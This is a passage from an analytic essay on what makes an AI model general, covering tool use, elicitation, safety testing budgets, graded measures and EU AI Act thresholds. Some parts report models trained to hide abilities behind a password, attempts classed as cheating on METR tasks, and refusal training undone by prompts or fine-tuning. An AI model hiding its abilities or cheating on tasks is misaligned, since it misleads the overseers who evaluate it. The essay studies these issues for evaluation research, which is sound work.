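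Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, tries to limit which external processes count as cognitive by requiring that a cognitive process belong to someone. A telescope transforms information and helps an astronomer see Saturn's rings, but what goes on inside it is not the astronomer's thinking. A process outside the body can still belong to a person. If surgeons routed a patient's gut through an external device that added missing enzymes, the digestion would still be the patient's, because it would still break down their food and supply their energy. Rowlands thinks that mental processes similarly belong to a person by being integrated into the person's psychological life. He admits that he cannot say exactly what this integration is, and argues only that people who keep the mind inside the head have the same difficulty.

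In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher suggest a different limit, that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means. Both proposals seem roughly right. A model that decides when to call an engine, and notices when the answer doesn't fit the question, has integrated the engine into its work to some extent. If the harness sends every position to the engine automatically, the model hasn't integrated it at all. But neither proposal is precise enough to settle a disputed test score.

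### Economic work and deployed settings

People in AI usually reach the one-system view without philosophy of mind, for example by defining general intelligence by the work a system can do. Sunehag's definition refers to all economically valuable human cognitive work, and OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither definition mentions tools. Forbidding them would be odd, since the human workers who set the standard use search engines and ask their colleagues. The charter's word "autonomous" limits how much help a system can get from people, but not from other software.

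Such a definition is closer to Chollet's the more paid work it covers. Separate preparation for each common task might be enough for most paid work, but not for all of it. A definition that covers all paid work therefore requires much of what Chollet's does, although it still doesn't take into account how much practice the system needed.

The other argument for this view concerns testing. In July 2026 OpenAI argued that people should compare models using tests with the same settings as its real products. ChatGPT and Codex keep a model's private reasoning from one step to the next, and summarise a long conversation when it outgrows the context window. ARC Prize's standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 did neither, and OpenAI's model scored far better once it had both. OpenAI had trained the model to work with access to its earlier reasoning, so the standard harness tested it in conditions it was not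 trained for. ARC Prize had chosen a generic harness to make models' weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer.

OpenAI's proposal is much like the condition of constant availability. It would count a calculator that every customer gets as part of the system, but not a chess engine that someone attached for a chess test. This is a sensible rule for predicting what customers will experience, as long as companies don't redesign their products around the tests.

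However, a company's products may differ in their settings. OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra come from its research environment or its developer interface, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its instructions and tools differ. Another drawback of letting each company use its own harness is that the test then compares products. That may be what a customer wants, but a researcher who wants to know which of two models learns better needs to keep the harness the same, or at least try each model in both harnesses.

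### A person who relays an engine's moves

Suppose someone who barely knows the rules of chess enters a tournament with a hidden earpiece, through which a friend reads out an engine's moves. With a strong engine, the person could beat the world champion. During the game, the engine is always available, easy to consult and completely trusted, so it meets all three conditions. But the person has shown no chess ability beyond moving the pieces correctly.

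This does not refute the one-system view, because the view credits the champion-level play to the pair rather than to the person. Clark similarly answered the joke about the pencil by arguing that being part of a system that thinks does not make the pencil a thinker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also recommends separating, for people who work with AI, what the combination achieves from what happens to the person's unaided ability.

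One way to find out what each part contributes is to replace one part at a time. Someone else relaying the chess engine's moves would get the same results, but the same person using a much weaker engine would start losing, so the chess skill is in the engine. The accountant, by contrast, could switch to another brand of spreadsheet and do nearly as well, but if a novice took over her spreadsheet, the accounts would soon be wrong. So it seems natural to credit her with the work, even though she could not do it without software.

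Anyone who judges a model and its tools as one system has to restate "the model is general" as the claim that this model, in this harness and with these tools, can do many kinds of task, including some for which nobody prepared the combination. A chess engine adds very little to that generality, because it improves the system only at chess. A thousand specialised programs would add much more, but the system would still face tasks that none of them covered, and would have to handle those with what it had, perhaps by writing the missing program itself.

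If an engineer writes the program instead, the engineer is part of the system that did the task. This is also consistent with the view, but the general system is then the model together with the company's engineers. By that standard, Deep Blue and its builders at IBM were already a general system in 1997, since the builders could have written a program for almost anything.

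## The view that failure without help may only show poor elicitation

A model that fails a task without tools may lack the ability, or it may have an ability that the test did not bring out. A failed test shows only that the model did not do the task under the conditions the testers chose. With a better prompt, a higher limit on computation or a little further training, it might have succeeded. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper on elicitation methods, refers to numerous cases in which people brought out abilities that a model had not shown before, sometimes long after the model's release. On this view, anyone who says that a model can't do something has to show that they seriously tried to get it to do so.

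### From grammar to machines

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what speakers know about their language, from performance, which is what they say or understand on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". People also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because their working memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. But someone who speaks only English and can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge, so the distinction doesn't excuse every failure.

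Psychologists have developed ways to test whether someone lacks an ability or has it but can't show it. Babies drop their favourite toys, either because they don't know that things fall or because they can't control their hands well. To find out which, researchers showed babies some objects that rested on a surface and others that floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, which suggests that they did know. The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence against an ability for language than his failure to speak.

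Firestone thinks comparisons between people and machines need the same care. Sometimes this means giving the machine a human limitation. Changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers, the changes that still fooled them made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least at a glance. It can also mean giving people a machine's limitation. One classifier had to pick from a fixed list of labels, and it gave a pattern of noise the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". People who had to pick from such labels agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

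One difference between people and machines remained after this scrutiny. Nine image classifiers of a type common at the time could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Poor human eyesight could not explain the gap, nor could the answer options, since people and machines chose between the same two labels. Firestone concluded that the networks probably did lack the ability. Those networks are old now, but ruling out the likely alternative explanations one at a time is still a good way to argue that a model lacks an ability.

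### Abilities that a test can hide

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a bias called "auxiliary oversight", the tendency to assume that a language model's failure on a test of some ability always shows that it lacks the ability. The failure may instead come from an auxiliary factor, which affects the result without being part of the ability.

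Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a dispute about analogies between strings of letters. In one kind of analogy, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models did at least as well as the average person on several kinds of new analogy, including this one. Lewis and Mitchell then tried a version with a shuffled alphabet. If the shuffled alphabet begins F, Q, B, T, M, then FQB becomes FQM. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly unless they can run code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet, so the counting may not be as hard for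 them. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain why the models did worse.

The reply works only if counting is separate from reasoning by analogy. Millière and Rathkopf would treat the two as separate if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when it succeeds. A model has seen the ordinary alphabet so often that it may never need to count along it, and counting would then be an auxiliary demand. But Lewis and Mitchell could answer that this was their point, since a model that succeeds only with a familiar sequence doesn't have a general skill.

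An experiment could settle part of this. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper about models that handle images as well as text, compares two probabilities for a task *X*:

natural capability = P(*X* succeeds | the tester supplies nothing)

intrinsic capability = P(*X* succeeds | the tester supplies correct answers to the steps that *X* depends on)

For the letter puzzles, the tester would tell the model each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet. If the model then did well, it could draw the analogy and had only been unable to count. If it still failed, counting was not the main problem. Even success would partly support Lewis and Mitchell, because a model that needs the tester to count for it is less general than one would infer from its scores with the ordinary alphabet.

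Limits on computation are another auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeatedly refines its internal state before it answers. Its task was to identify whether the glow sticks or the jars were too big in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars. The same model, given the same question, ranked the wrong answer, "jars", higher after a few rounds and "glow sticks" higher after more rounds. A model's own workings can also interfere with an ability. Small networks that have learned a correct method for a type of addition can keep making mistakes for a while because answers they memorised earlier still affect the output.

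Some causes of failure are more mundane. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable output, ambiguous wording and grading software that misreads an answer, and therefore draws no conclusion from a single failed question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions models that can't answer in the required format on a false-belief test, which asks what a person with mistaken information will think. Such a model may still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one.

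Some help that looks like special preparation only gives a model what people already had. In one comparison, people beat language models at sentences with deeply nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, which the models had not. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Anyone who counts special preparation against generality should therefore also check how much preparation the people received.

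### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, turn this view into a definition. They start from what they think most people in the field assume, that a model can do a task if it reliably does it under some set of conditions. The conditions include the prompt, the settings that control how the software picks each word, and the rest of the software around the weights.

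This definition counts successes that are only coincidences. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers. Philosophers have long proposed that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to models, proposing that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

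A model tries to add, in this sense, if addition is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has wishes or intentions. The usual way to check is to change the input. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but writing "plus" for "+" should not. The model that outputs 57 on instruction fails this test because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to output 57, but it fails because its answer can change when only the wording does. Harding and Sharadin expect that some cases will also require looking inside the model.

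To apply the definition, a tester discards every output that was not an attempt and measures how often the rest succeed. A refusal is therefore not evidence of inability. If a model only relays a chess engine's moves, those outputs don't count as attempts to find good moves either, because the model would relay bad moves just as readily.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights, so on their account fine-tuning makes a new model. The new model's abilities are not direct evidence of what the old one could do. But if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, they accept the new model's ability as indirect evidence that the old model already had it. They also suggest that the amount of computation needed for fine-tuning could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

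Fine-tuning can also change how often a model tries. For example, companies train models on people's preferences so that they will refuse to write hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly leaves the ability in place, because suitable prompts or a little more fine-tuning can undo the training. Their definition has difficulty with a model trained so perfectly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest adding a requirement that the model have a real probability of making the attempt.

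### Why safety testers look for the most a model could do

After a company releases a model, users will share prompts, build harnesses and, if they can download the weights, train the model further. The company can't predict everything they will do, so a safety tester wants an upper bound, a level of ability that users are unlikely to get the model to exceed. Because testers can't try every prompt and tool, they try hard to get a high score and then allow for what they may have missed.

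*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ways to draw out a model's abilities. They include prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts, and tools such as a command line or internet access. A tester can also generate several answers and keep the best one, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI also considers who might misuse the model, because criminals differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and how much computation they can afford.

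Computation has become one of the most important of these conditions. AISI observes that until recently a bigger token budget rarely changed the results of its cybersecurity tests, because models got stuck early. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours when they had 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when they had 50 million. On one simulated attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. If scores are still rising when a test stops, AISI regards the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. More computation doesn't always help. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

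METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, had similar difficulties when it tried its software tasks in the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell (METR, 2026). It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million, and warned that these budgets might have been too small. In several runs, Claude spent most of its attempt on an automated script that never printed its results, so Claude could not use them. Such a run does not show that the model could not do the task.

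Testers can also allow for later progress. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it aggressively extrapolated the recent trend in the length of tasks that models could do by another six months. It judged that further development would still pose a low risk of the kinds it was considering, unless progress suddenly sped up. METR based this judgment partly on OpenAI's account of how well it had elicited the model's abilities.

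According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) then treated the model as having High capability, a formal risk level, in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in improving AI itself.

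This arrangement improves elicitation but makes independent checking harder. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations up to September 2026, and all those of OpenAI or Anthropic models were partnerships with the developer. METR takes no payment for this work, but without a company's help it would probably underestimate what that company's models can do.

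The methods on AISI's list do not change the model's weights. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested whether changing them works better by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then trying to elicit the ability without the password. Because the models were known to have the ability, any failure was a failure of elicitation. Fine-tuning worked best. This is a good reason for safety testers to use it, but a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to recover than one that a model happens not to show.

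### If every ability is latent

This view faces a serious objection when it relies on fine-tuning. With enough data and computation, almost any large neural network can learn almost any task that networks can learn. If success after training shows that the ability was already there, then a network with random weights has a latent ability to play chess and to translate Finnish. Every network would have nearly every ability, so saying that a model had a particular ability would be uninformative. Harding and Sharadin can't reply that fine-tuning is different in kind from training, because they think the two differ only in degree.

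Allowing repeated attempts leads to a similar problem. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, it would write a correct proof of any provable theorem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰. Harding and Sharadin exclude UNIFORM by requiring reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes such a requirement more exact by fixing a compute budget and setting two thresholds for the probability of success. Below a tiny probability ε, success is practically impossible, and above a much higher probability δ, the model can do the task reliably.

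*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. This answers the objection about training, because no prompt will get a random network to play chess. But the distinction misclassifies some abilities. A tester who relied on ordinary prompts and didn't know the password could easily conclude that a model from *The Elicitation Game* lacked its hidden ability. A long prompt can also teach a model something new, such as how to play a game invented yesterday, and the definition would count that ability as latent.

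A better reply is that any claim about a latent ability has to name a budget of data, computation and human effort. Let *b* be the budget and *h* any form of help, and define

*S*(*M*, *T*, *b*) = the best score of model *M* on task *T* with any *h* that costs no more than *b*.

A bigger budget never lowers *S*. The objection is that *S* eventually becomes high for almost every network, which is true but doesn't show what *S* is at smaller budgets. Suppose model M from the earlier chess example and a randomly initialized network of the same design both train on games and then attempt 100 puzzles. The figures are again invented.

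| Games in the training data | Puzzles M solves | Puzzles the random network solves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 72 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 75 | 70 |

After a million games the two score nearly the same, so M's score of 75 is hardly evidence that M could play all along. Its score of 60 after a thousand games is much better evidence that M started with something useful, though that might have been either chess skill or an ability to learn quickly. Researchers have other measures for telling those apart.

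The budget reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it needs someone to choose the budget.

Safety testers can base their budget for elicitation on the people they are worried about, since a lone amateur and a government have different resources. A claim of generality involves no such person, so the choice of budget is much more arbitrary. Budgets also go out of date as computation gets cheaper, and human effort is hard to measure, because one engineer may find in an hour a prompt that another would never think of.

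A budget also doesn't restrict what the help contains. Attaching a chess engine takes little money or time, so almost any model that can call a program will play superb chess on a small budget. A safety tester should include such help, because a malicious user would. Someone who wants to know what the model itself contributes should exclude the engine, or at least count its chess knowledge against the budget.

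### From an upper bound to a claim of generality

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how far apart a cautious upper bound and a demonstrated ability can be. eWeek (2026) reports that METR estimated the model could handle tasks of 11.3 hours if attempts it classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. According to R&D World, excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Someone planning for the worst might reasonably prepare for a model that can do very long tasks, but the 270-hour figure is not sound evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can do them.

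When it is unclear whether a model has a dangerous ability, safety testers are right to assume that it does, because underestimating the ability may lead to a disaster, while overestimating it may delay a useful product. A company that advertises its model as general doesn't have this reason to assume abilities the model hasn't shown.

Even successes that testers have actually observed may not add up to generality, because the testers can choose different help for each task. What they find out is that

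for every task *T* there is some help *h* with which the model succeeds.

Generality in the sense of handling tasks that nobody prepared for requires something stronger:

there is some help *h* with which the model succeeds at every task *T* in a wide range, and nobody chose *h* with knowledge of *T*.

A model could satisfy the first statement for a thousand tasks even if each task required different prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning, designed by someone who understood that task. The first statement is the one that matters for safety, because a criminal with a single purpose needs only one kind of help that works. The second would be much easier to satisfy if the model could write its own prompts and tools and train itself when necessary, because the same general setup would then cover all thousand tasks.

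## The view that generality is a matter of degree or the wrong target

A claim that a model can handle "a wide range" of tasks doesn't specify how wide the range has to be. A model that can handle 40 kinds of task is more general than one that can handle four, but neither 10 nor 30 is a natural cutoff for calling a model general. Some researchers conclude that "Is this model general?" is a bad question. Some of them would instead measure how general a model is, and others would stop aiming for generality.

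The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the fullest case against asking whether an AI model has general capability in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the more kinds of goal and environment it covers. Even a very simple system achieves some goals, and no finite system could achieve every goal everywhere, so every system falls somewhere between those extremes. Generality also has a huge number of dimensions. For example, a system can be good at law and bad at finding its way around a building. Reducing these dimensions to one number requires listing the types of task and weighting each one, and they think no list or set of weights is uniquely correct. One method might give a system 3.56, while another that is about as plausible gives a very different figure.

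If one system can do everything another can at least as well, and can also do more, it is more general however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument matters most when each system is better than the other at some tasks, as is usual with two leading models, or with a model and a person.

They call AI a "strange" intelligence because its strengths and weaknesses need not follow the human pattern. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. If intelligence were a single scale, that mistake would put the classifier far below any person. But one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test isn't enough to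 show that a system has general intelligence either.

By this reasoning, a model that can't play chess without special training merely has a gap, as every intelligence does. That is a fair defence of a model with a few gaps, but a much weaker one of a model that fails at most kinds of task until somebody prepares it for each.

### Averaging over many tasks

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring how generally and reliably a model performs instead of how intelligent it is. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI and keep only "generality", the assumption that a system should do well across many tasks. The two they drop are "stability", the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and "realism", the assumption that intelligence is a real property that explains the system's success.

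To illustrate the distinction, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot fails at polo. The second looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds none that fits all three sports. The third improves the robot's average performance across the three and succeeds. The example explains the distinction but is hardly evidence for it, since Dhar and colleagues made up the results.

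Their measure of generality is the average

*E*(*M*) = Avg_{*t*∼*Q*} [ *f*_M(*t*) ],

where *f*_M(*t*) is model *M*'s score on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* describes how often each task comes up. Their main theoretical argument comes from multitask learning, the study of systems that learn many tasks together. They argue that testing a model on *n* tasks, instead of one, reduces the error in estimating its average by a factor of about √*n*.

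The proof incorrectly concludes that, with *n* tasks and *m* questions per task, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). That would make 2,500 questions on one task as informative as 100 questions on each of 25 tasks. The conclusion doesn't follow from the previous step, which has separate terms for the number of questions and the number of tasks. Suppose a model's true scores differ between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After 2,500 questions on one task, a tester knows the score on that task very precisely, but the typical error in estimating the average over all tasks is still about 20 points. With 100 questions on each of 25 tasks, it is about 4 points. The error does shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* if the number of questions per task stays the same and the tasks are a random sample from *Q*.

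The tasks in the test need to be a random sample of *Q*, and special preparation can make them unrepresentative. If developers trained a model for the 25 tasks in the test and neglected the rest of *Q*, its average on the test overestimates its average over *Q*. Testers therefore need tasks that nobody singled out for preparation, even though the measure itself does not take preparation into account. A developer who prepared the model equally well for everything in *Q* would have made it general by this definition.

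Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can mislead, because one model may fail only trivial tasks while another with the same average fails only the hardest. They therefore also look at how a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, and score generality as the reciprocal of the spread:

Γ = 1/*S*, where *S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*.

Here ψ(*h*) is the success rate at difficulty *h*, and *h̄* is the average difficulty of the model's successes. Used alone, this formula favors weaker models. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores eight times as high as one that solves everything up to difficulty 4. The formula makes sense only alongside a measure of the difficulty of the tasks a model can do.

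### Are people general?

People are the usual example of general intelligence, but Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play.

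Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he thinks brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

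LeCun argued his side at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored. The paper distinguishes two senses in which people might be general. In the first, an ordinary educated adult can already do many broadly useful things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. In the second, people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing.

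Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims are circular, because they define generality by what people can do and then use people as the example of it. They answer the first by pointing out that an ordinary adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. They answer the second by arguing that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him isn't particularly difficult. The comparison with Turing machines doesn't persuade them either, because a brain with limited memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

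Neither standard helps much in judging an AI system. Hassabis's "enough time and memory (and data)" puts no limit on any of the three, so almost any large network would meet his standard. But if a system must handle all possible problems to be general, nothing finite is general, and a person would fail the standard just as a chess engine would.

Hassabis's remark about the 747 is a better argument because it concerns something people have done. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. If that range includes designing aircraft, it is so wide that their disagreement with Hassabis is mostly about the meaning of "general".

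### Measuring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as the goal of research with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, as well as learn useful tasks they can't do. They would judge progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, arguing that researchers can measure this but could never complete a checklist of skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to calling such a system general and to using people as the benchmark.

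Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that devotes limited resources to one task should do it better than a system that spreads them over many. Their example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures by concentrating on that problem. They see no reason for the same AI to predict protein structures and fold laundry. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem is weak support, because it averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, while the tasks people care about often have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share structure and reduce it when they compete.

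On this view, needing a chess engine doesn't count against a language model, since the paper recommends combining specialists into larger systems where necessary. But learning speed also depends on earlier preparation, so a fair comparison would have to adjust for it, as Chollet's formula does. Testers would also have to decide whether to measure learning speed in hours, examples or computation, because a model might learn a game overnight by playing it ten million times.

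### What a graded claim looks like

A graded claim replaces "this model is general" with how many kinds of task the model can do, how well, and after how much preparation. Suppose, using invented figures, that two systems face the same 100 kinds of task, drawn at random from a long list of paid work, and "competent" means as good as an ordinary professional.

| Kinds of task, out of 100 | System A | System B |
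|---|---|---|
| Competent with no task-specific preparation | 60 | 30 |
| Competent after 20 worked examples of each | 75 | 40 |
| Competent after engineers train it or build tools for each | 80 | 95 |
| Better than the best human after that same work by engineers | 5 | 40 |

A company with many engineers and a predictable workload should choose B, and one that can't predict its work should choose A. Someone who thinks special preparation counts against generality will look mainly at the first two rows, and a safety tester mainly at the last two. They can agree on every number and still disagree about which system is more general. The profile still depends on the kind of arbitrary choices that Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain about, since someone had to write the list of tasks and decide what counts as competent, but readers can see those choices and make different ones.

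### Where EU law draws a line

The practical objection to this view is that some decisions need a yes or a no. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but gives no number for either.

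Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about this much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data. The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality, but companies can estimate it fairly easily.

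The test has exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or only play chess. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it displays significant generality.

A more direct test would measure the abilities themselves. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's research service, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose scoring models in four areas, such as logical reasoning and learning new concepts, and then combining the scores. The way the scores are combined can change which model ranks higher. A model that scored 90, 90, 90 and 10 would have a higher ordinary average than one that scored 60 in every area (70 against 60), but a lower harmonic mean (30 against 60), because the harmonic mean penalises low scores heavily. Burden and colleagues consider both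 methods and leave the threshold to policymakers.

These choices can now cost companies money. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

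The objection shows that regulators need a cut-off, but generality can still be a matter of degree. Most countries treat people as adults at 18, although people mature gradually. The cut-off also doesn't settle whether special preparation undermines a claim of generality, because a model can be general-purpose in EU law even if its developers prepared it separately for every task it can do.

The law does have to deal with special training by a second company. If the original company trains its model further, the Commission still regards the result as the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. A company that can't find out or estimate the original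 figure uses a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk.

For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning usually takes far less than that, so a company could train this model to play superb chess without reaching the threshold. Attaching a chess engine involves no training, so it wouldn't count. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the threshold was set high to exempt most fine-tuning, so that developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation.

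Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) say in a companion study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They suggest comparing the two models' abilities or individual answers directly, or using a proxy that is easier to measure, such as computation, if experiments show that it predicts changes in behaviour. A direct comparison could detect a drastic change caused by a short training run, which the one-third rule would miss. It could also detect when a modification has narrowed what a model can do, which Pacchiardi and colleagues note may happen and could affect whether the model still counts as general-purpose.

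## Does further training reveal an ability or create one?

Suppose a model plays chess well only after training on games. If the training revealed an existing ability, the new score is evidence about the original model's ability to play chess. If the training created the ability, the score shows only that the original model could learn chess from those games. Safety testers need to know whether an ability was already there, because a stranger may be able to bring out a hidden ability with very little effort. The distinction also matters to anyone who thinks special preparation counts against generality, because preparation contributes much more to a created ability than to a revealed one.

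Harding and Sharadin treat success after a little fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original model. But the amount of training is only a rough guide to how much the model learned from it, because a short run can contain many new facts and a long one can repeat what the model already knew. Researchers have tested the question more directly by measuring how much information the training supplied, and by checking whether the original model sometimes succeeds when it gets many attempts.

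### How much information the training supplied

A pianist needs only the title to play a sonata they already know, but needs the whole score to play one they have never learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. Its measure, excess description length (EDL), estimates how many bits of useful information a model takes from its training examples.

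Each example consists of a question and its correct answer, the label. The model gives every possible answer a probability, and a label with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so a label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 takes 4. The better the model predicts the labels, the fewer bits they take.

Donoway and colleagues explain the calculation by imagining two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the first label in a code based on the model's predictions, which uses few bits for likely labels. Both then train their copies on that label in exactly the same way, and Alice sends the second label using the updated predictions. They repeat this for the rest of the list. By the end, Bob can reproduce Alice's trained model.

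Not all of those bits improved the model, because some labels contain details that even the finished model could not predict. EDL therefore subtracts what the finished model would need for the same number of new labels:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *n* · *L*_test(θ\*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) is the loss on label *y*ᵢ for question *x*ᵢ just before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L*_test(θ\*) is the finished model's average loss per label on new questions. A developer can calculate EDL from an ordinary training log and a test set. If the labels are random, the model may memorise them, but that doesn't help with new questions, so EDL is about zero.

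Suppose two models both start by guessing evenly among 16 possible answers, so they would score about the same on an ordinary test. Model A has the ability and only needs to learn what the questions require. Encoding its first four labels takes 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and each later label takes 0.5. Model B has to learn the subject. Encoding its first four labels takes 4, 4, 3.9 and 3.9 bits, and it needs 1,000 examples to get down to 0.5 bits per label. These figures are invented.

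| | Cost of the training labels | Cost of as many new labels afterwards | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A after 4 examples | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A after 1,000 | 504 | 500 | 4 | 0.004 |
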